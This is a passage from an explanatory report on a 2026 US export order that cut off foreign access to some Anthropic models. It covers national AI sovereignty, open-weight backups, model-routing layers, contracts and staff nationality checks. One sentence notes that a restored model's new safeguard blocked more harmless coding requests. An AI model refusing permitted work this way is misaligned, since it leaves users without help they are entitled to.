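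An open-weight model is the obvious choice for those servers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the cluster prices above ($30,000 to $50,000 per chip). A national health service would need many such installations, but a ministry could start with one. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the weights themselves, because a foreign hosting service can close as suddenly as an API. They also advise countries to practise switching over.

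Much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski described an older model as a minimum that would still leave defenders behind the strongest attackers. A reserve model looks like a better option now than it did in August, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests.

Relying on Chinese open-weight models still carries political risks from both China and the United States. China could keep later models closed, and in July there were reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. An association writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies objected, as did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. If the United States began to regulate which foreign models its allies could use, it might control a dependent country's access to both its main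 models and its backups.

Countries can spread the cost of computing power by pooling it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed in June that the EU share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. But a country whose share of the servers is abroad still depends on another government. Portugal would probably be safer relying on a data centre in Germany than on one in Texas, because Portugal and Germany are both bound by EU law. A consortium that spans continents, however, would need its own rules on who gets priority in a crisis.

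All of these systems need people who can test and run them. The directive may have made recruitment easier for other countries, since it restricted foreign staff at Anthropic. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States had already fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford University figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. But researchers also need jobs, and the French AI and Digital Council says that France has very few at the frontier outside the companies Mistral and AMI Labs.

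For a country with little money, ordinary security should come first. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on patching, passwords and monitoring in critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. Ordinary security does not help a company that has lost access to a coding assistant, and it gets harder as AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

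### The lessons of GPS and encryption

GPS, the US satellite navigation system, is an earlier example of a technology that most of the world used and one country controlled. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterward kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friendly countries will duplicate a vital technology if one state can switch it off, because they never fully trust that state's assurances.

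Europe's plans since June fit that pattern, but frontier AI is harder to copy than satellite navigation. A satellite system that gives an accurate position today will still be useful in ten years, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading GPS, and no AI plan can allow for such a long delay.

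Selective denial is also easier with AI than with GPS. The United States can order Anthropic to close the account of one hospital in Lyon, whereas jamming the hospital's GPS would also affect its neighbours. This lets it put pressure on one customer or country with much less damage to its own interests.

The United States loosened its 1990s controls on encryption as the methods spread. Open-weight models spread in much the same way, so a dependent country might conclude that it only has to wait for controls on AI models to loosen too.

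Waiting worked well for encryption because a good program was enough. If nobody could break a French bank's encryption, it didn't matter whether the US government had something better. But a bank that defends its network with an old AI model has to worry about attackers with a newer one. Woodward and Rogoyski add that even if controls on AI eventually fail, a country locked out for months or years suffers in the meantime.

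Limits on access to a particular model resemble those on encryption more than those on GPS, because others can soon download something similar. Governments are still responding much as they did to GPS, with allies already paying for alternatives they may never need.

### Would older models be enough for poorer countries?

Unequal access could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Companies without the best models may lose ground to foreign competitors that have them. Woodward and Rogoyski think this could matter as much as security for small economies that sell digital services. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, told Fortune that AI sovereignty is a question of "democracy and a kind of equitable world order".

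Delayed access may hurt research more than ordinary business. Suppose laboratories in Nairobi and Boston are looking for the same drug target, and only the Boston one has a model that can analyse the data in a week. If the Nairobi laboratory gets the model six months later, the Boston one may already have published. Results bring grants and staff, so a short delay can have lasting effects.

The June directive treated Kenya and France alike. Inequality arises when companies and governments choose whom to admit or readmit. The Financial Times named fourteen countries in Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing, and all but India are high-income. Anthropic was choosing organisations whose failure could affect very large numbers of people. That is a reasonable way to protect the most people quickly, but it favours countries that already produce widely used software.

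The main reply is that older or open models can do most of what poorer countries need. A clinic that wants to translate leaflets into Swahili probably gains little from the newest model. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars and may help more people than access to Mythos would. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy institute that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, thinks countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI already available. The French AI and Digital Council fears that AI will become a scarce resource, but concedes that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet.

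That reply is convincing for translation, teaching and routine office work. It is weaker for research and cyber defence, where people compete against others who have better tools. It also depends on users being able to run the older model themselves. A university that can't spend $2 million on chips has to rent access from a host, probably abroad, and could lose that access, as Fable 5's users did.

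The reply also depends on Chinese developers, because they publish the strongest open-weight models. If Beijing stopped them from publishing these models, Kenya would lose its best substitute for American AI, and it has much less than Japan to offer in exchange for access to American models.

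## What do access tiers require of an international product team?

Suppose an American software firm has 40 engineers in Austin, 25 in Berlin and 35 in Bangalore. Eight of the Austin engineers hold temporary work visas, and the other 32 are citizens or permanent residents. Two of the Berlin engineers are American citizens. The firm sells a coding agent to 200 businesses in 20 countries, and 60 of those businesses are American. Every night the agent reads each customer's code, sends parts of it to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API and proposes fixes. The firm's own engineers use the agent too.

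### The day the order arrives

The firm would have heard nothing when the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 4:21 p.m. Austin time on 12 June 2026. The outage tracker IsDown logged Anthropic's suspension notice about three and a half hours later, when it was Friday evening in Austin, 2:50 a.m. on Saturday in Berlin and 6:20 a.m. in Bangalore. AWS posted its own notice 36 minutes after that, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The first person at the firm to notice might have been an engineer in Bangalore who found that the night's repairs had stopped halfway.

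Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone, so the firm did not have to separate permitted users from others. After the next order, a developer with better identity checks might keep serving permitted users and rely on its customers to keep the others out. The rest of this section assumes that this happens and that the order has the same wording as the June letter.

The 32 citizens and permanent residents in Austin could keep using the model. The eight visa holders could not, because giving them access would count as a deemed export. Everyone in Berlin and Bangalore would also lose access. On a literal reading of the letter, that includes the two Americans in Berlin. In total, 68 of the 100 people working on the same code would lose the model.

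Licences would be a slow remedy. According to Just Security, each application for a foreign employee covers one person and includes a resume, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The June controls ended after 18 days, quite possibly before the firm would have received decisions on its eight applications.

The firm might instead get onto a government list like the one of 26 June, which also covered foreign employees. If the list named only the Austin company, its eight visa holders could use the model, but engineers employed by a separate subsidiary in Bangalore might not qualify. Contractors might not qualify either.

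The 140 foreign customers would lose any service that depends on the model. The 60 American customers are harder to deal with, because they employ foreigners too. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, argues that a developer wanting to stay open would have to show that its customers could also bar foreign users. The product team's firm might then have to ask all 60 companies which of their programmers were US persons. Moving every customer to another model would be quicker.

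Automated calls to a model are the easiest to miss. When an engineer in Bangalore saves new code, a server in Virginia starts an agent that sends the code to the model and posts a fix for the engineer to read. Blocking logins from India would not stop this call, because nobody signs in and the API key belongs to a machine account with no nationality.

Greenberg Traurig suggests looking for such calls by checking model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings in both test and live systems. An alias is a name, such as "latest", that can switch to a new model without anyone at the firm changing anything. Software the firm buys may also use a restricted model, so Forrester recommends asking suppliers which models they use and whether they have tested replacements. The firm could also check its list against its bills, which would include charges for calls that everyone has forgotten.

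Greenberg Traurig also advises companies to record when access stopped and which model they used instead. For the coding agent, the company should be able to tell who triggered each call and who received the answer.

### What the law required and what was precaution

Commerce addressed the June letter to Anthropic's chief executive, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic's customers are not known to have received letters, so the licence requirement did not bind them directly. But American export rules forbid anyone from proceeding with a transaction they know is a violation. If Anthropic had left Fable 5 running, a customer could not safely have helped barred users reach it. Once Anthropic switched the model off, no customer could have broken that rule by using it.

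Most of the advice law firms gave customers in June was therefore precautionary, and Greenberg Traurig worded much of its own as things companies "may want to" do.

| Action | Did the June directive require it of customers? | Why a firm might do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| List every call to the model | No | It cannot reroute calls it doesn't know about |
| Find out which staff are US persons | No | Useful if a developer keeps serving some users |
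| Record when access stopped and what replaced it | No | Evidence if a regulator or customer asks |
| Apply for a licence | No; the letter told Anthropic to apply | Might be necessary if the firm received its own letter |

A firm that sells an AI service abroad could realistically face the situation in the last row. Mayer Brown describes two ways to read the government's position. Under the broad reading, companies could need licences to offer hosted AI to foreigners or to let foreign staff maintain AI systems. Under the narrow reading, the government was concerned only with how these models could help attackers. Commerce withdrew the controls without saying which reading was right.

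The letter named the models but not their output, so engineers in Bangalore could keep working with repairs that Fable 5 had already written. An output might itself be controlled technology, which matters if the agent writes working exploits but rarely if it fixes a payroll program.

The firm's ordinary duties still applied, including those under its contracts, privacy law and employment law. A hurried response to the directive could easily have breached one of them.

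### How much disruption there was

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, removed Fable 5 from every version of its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June and apologised to users (GitHub, 2026). Copilot's other Claude models kept working.

The strongest claim of harm comes from Legion LegalTech's lawsuit against the government. The company told the court that it had lost the tool at the centre of its development and that the damage was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion needed to show serious harm to win its case. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable. Losing a new model can slow a company down, but it is hard to see how the model could have become essential to Legion's survival in that time.

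*90 Minutes To Shutdown*, a news article reproduced by the Indian security company Quick Heal, quotes several Indian executives. One of them, Ashish Tandon of the security firm Indusface, said teams "lost access to frontier models overnight, with no warning and no recourse". The article doesn't name any company that missed a deadline or lost a customer.

Forrester thinks substantial damage to large companies was unlikely, because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. One small developer's account, *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes moving automated work to Claude Opus 4.8 without any project stalling. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of total losses. The available evidence suggests that the disruption affected many users but was mostly minor, largely because the model was so new. An order against a model that companies had used for a year would do far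 more damage.

### Building a product that can change models

The firm can put a layer of software between its product and the models. For each request, the layer would:

1. Receive the customer's name, the user's location and employer, and the feature in use.
2. Look up which models that combination may use.
3. Choose the best permitted model that has passed the firm's tests for the feature.
4. Record which model actually answered.

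If any information is missing, the layer should choose an unrestricted model. The last step is necessary because the provider may substitute another model itself, as it does for some requests to Fable 5. The layer's main drawback is that a mistake in it can stop the agent for all 200 customers at once. Someone also has to keep the permissions table up to date.

The layer is useful only if another model can do the work. A fallback from the same provider is the easiest to add, and it would have worked in June, though not perfectly. IsDown recorded elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute, 73 minutes after the suspension notice. Displaced Fable users may not have caused those errors, since the log doesn't give a cause and other Claude models also had errors that week. In August an outage of about 3.4 hours affected Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 together, according to IsDown's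 *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A fallback from a second provider would have protected the firm from that outage.

A second American provider might not help if the US government restricted several companies' models at once. Forrester calls the instinct to abandon American models for foreign ones "understandable and wrong", because a foreign supplier's government could restrict access too. But it recommends considering providers in other regions and locally run models as backups.

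Models respond differently to the same instructions, so the firm needs separate prompts and tests for each model. Suppose the agent has five features, each with 200 test tasks that cost $1.50 each to run. Testing one model then costs $1,500, or $18,000 a year if the firm does it monthly. Two fallback models add $36,000 a year, plus the time engineers spend writing the prompts and reading the results.

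Even a well-tested fallback may be worse than the restricted model. Suppose customers accept 80 of every 100 repairs from the restricted model and 65 from the fallback, and that it takes 20 minutes to check and reject a bad one. A customer in Berlin using the fallback spends five more hours on every 100 repairs than a customer in Dallas using the restricted model, for the same subscription price. The firm could move everyone to the fallback, which would be fairer but would make the product worse for the Americans. It could instead charge less where the product is weaker.

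Whatever the firm chooses, it should tell users which model they are getting and which features have changed. Users reacted badly to Anthropic's hidden downgrade of some Fable 5 answers. The agent might keep proposing repairs with the fallback model but stop applying them automatically until the firm has tested that feature. Customers will complain and some will ask for a discount, but they will know to check the repairs more carefully.

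The firm should test a restored model again before switching back to it. When Fable 5 returned, its new safeguard blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a developer's test on the day the model returned and also covers changes to the regions where it ran.

### Contracts and refunds

*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations. Legion claims in its complaint that it has a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). But Legion sued the government, and Anthropic's terms allow such a suspension and disclaim liability for the losses.

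The Austin firm is unlikely to get Anthropic to promise uninterrupted access. It could ask Anthropic to give notice of an interruption as soon as the law permits, which Hogue-Spears recommends, and ask for the right to spend prepaid credit on another model.

A product team has more control over its contracts with its own customers. If it promises "a coding agent" rather than "Fable 5", it can change models without breaking the contract. It also needs a clause that lets it suspend service when its supplier does, and another that requires customers to follow the model provider's rules. An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms required business customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users complied with its usage policy.

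A fallback model could greatly reduce the refunds a firm owes during a suspension. Suppose each customer pays $3,000 a month and the contract promises a refund for days without service. An 18-day suspension with no fallback would cost the firm $1,800 per customer, or $360,000 in all. With a fallback, the firm might instead give a 20 percent discount for those days, which would cost $72,000. The $288,000 saved would pay for eight years of the extra testing, excluding usage fees and engineers' time. The fallback would also help in ordinary outages. On 16 July, when up to 31 percent of Copilot's Fable 5 requests failed, users could avoid the problem by choosing another model, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026).

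Banks, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure may need more than a refund when a supplier fails, because they often have legal duties to keep working. Mishcon de Reya expects regulators to ask them about relying on a single AI provider. They may want to see the results of their supplier's fallback tests before signing a contract.

### Customer data and staff nationality

The firm could breach a customer contract if its routing layer switches providers during an outage. If a German bank has agreed that only Anthropic may process its code, for example, the firm can't send that code to another provider just because Anthropic is unavailable. Greenberg Traurig advises checking customer commitments, data-handling limits and industry rules before changing models. The firm should do this when it signs the contract, because it won't have time when access is suspended.

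The provider may also keep more data for the restricted model than for the one it replaced. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5. For the later Fable 5.1, retention is the default in Copilot, but some eligible enterprise customers can use the model without it, according to a September notice from GitHub (2026). A firm that has promised its customers that no provider will store their code may have to avoid using these models for those customers.

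Records about staff are more sensitive. The law firm Steptoe observed that global firms might have to decide which employees may use which tools "sorted by citizenship rather than role". In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh advised companies to know which of their American team members could keep using a restricted model. That is reasonable preparation, but a firm that collects everyone's passport to do it then has sensitive records to protect.

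Under wording like June's, the firm would not need to ask employees in Berlin or Bangalore their nationality, because their location alone would bar them. It would need to ask only if an order treated some nationalities abroad differently. In Berlin, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would then require a legal basis for collecting the information. A legal obligation counts as a basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American order would not qualify. The firm would probably have to show that it had a legitimate interest and that the employees' rights did not outweigh it.

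In Austin the difficulty is discrimination law. As Sperino, in *Complying with Export Laws Without Importing Discrimination Liability*, explains, employers often hear that they should not ask job applicants about citizenship, while the deemed-export rules may require them to find out. The Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) gives practical advice:

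- Check only workers whose jobs involve controlled items, and tell them why.
- Make clear to applicants and staff that US persons include more than citizens.
- Keep the check, and any copied documents, separate from Form I-9, which employers use to confirm that a new worker may work in the United States.
- Don't use export rules as a reason to limit a job to citizens.

General Motors mistakenly combined its export checks with its checks on permission to work, and had to stop requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports as a condition of employment, according to the National Law Review. The Austin firm could avoid this mistake by asking only the engineers who use the model and recording a yes or no, without keeping a copy of the passport.

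An employer that sponsors a worker for an H-1B visa must certify whether the worker will need an export licence (Upadhyay, 2026, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*), so the firm may already have done this for its eight visa holders. A new order could make those certifications out of date, even if the firm answered honestly. Upadhyay puts the maximum civil fine for an export violation at about $374,000 or more, so the firm would have good reason to review those cases first.

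The Justice Department's guidance allows employers to limit hiring by citizenship or immigration status when a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires it. A letter to another company would be a weak basis for refusing to hire visa holders. The guidance also covers only one federal statute, and other laws may forbid treating existing staff differently because of their national origin. The firm could avoid the question by giving everyone the fallback model. Its 32 US persons would then lose access to a better tool, which may be acceptable under an 18-day order but perhaps not under one that lasts for years.

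### When a small team can do less

A team of five with one feature and ten customers does not need most of this. At the same prices, a fallback would save it $14,400 in an 18-day suspension, so it should not spend $36,000 a year on testing. It could instead test one fallback on 200 tasks every three months for $1,200 a year. It could also keep the model's name in a single setting, list every place that calls the model, and put a suspension clause in its contracts. It has no reason to collect anyone's nationality unless an order or a supplier requires it.

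A team needs to be able to change models even if it thinks another directive is unlikely. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire six models from Copilot on 1 September, with a limited exception that lets some subscribers keep using one of them. The difference from June is that GitHub's users had a month's notice and Anthropic's had none.

Even a small team may need a fallback that starts automatically if its agent works unattended or its customers can't wait. A three-person company whose agent repairs a hospital's software overnight needs one, because everyone who could change the setting may be asleep.
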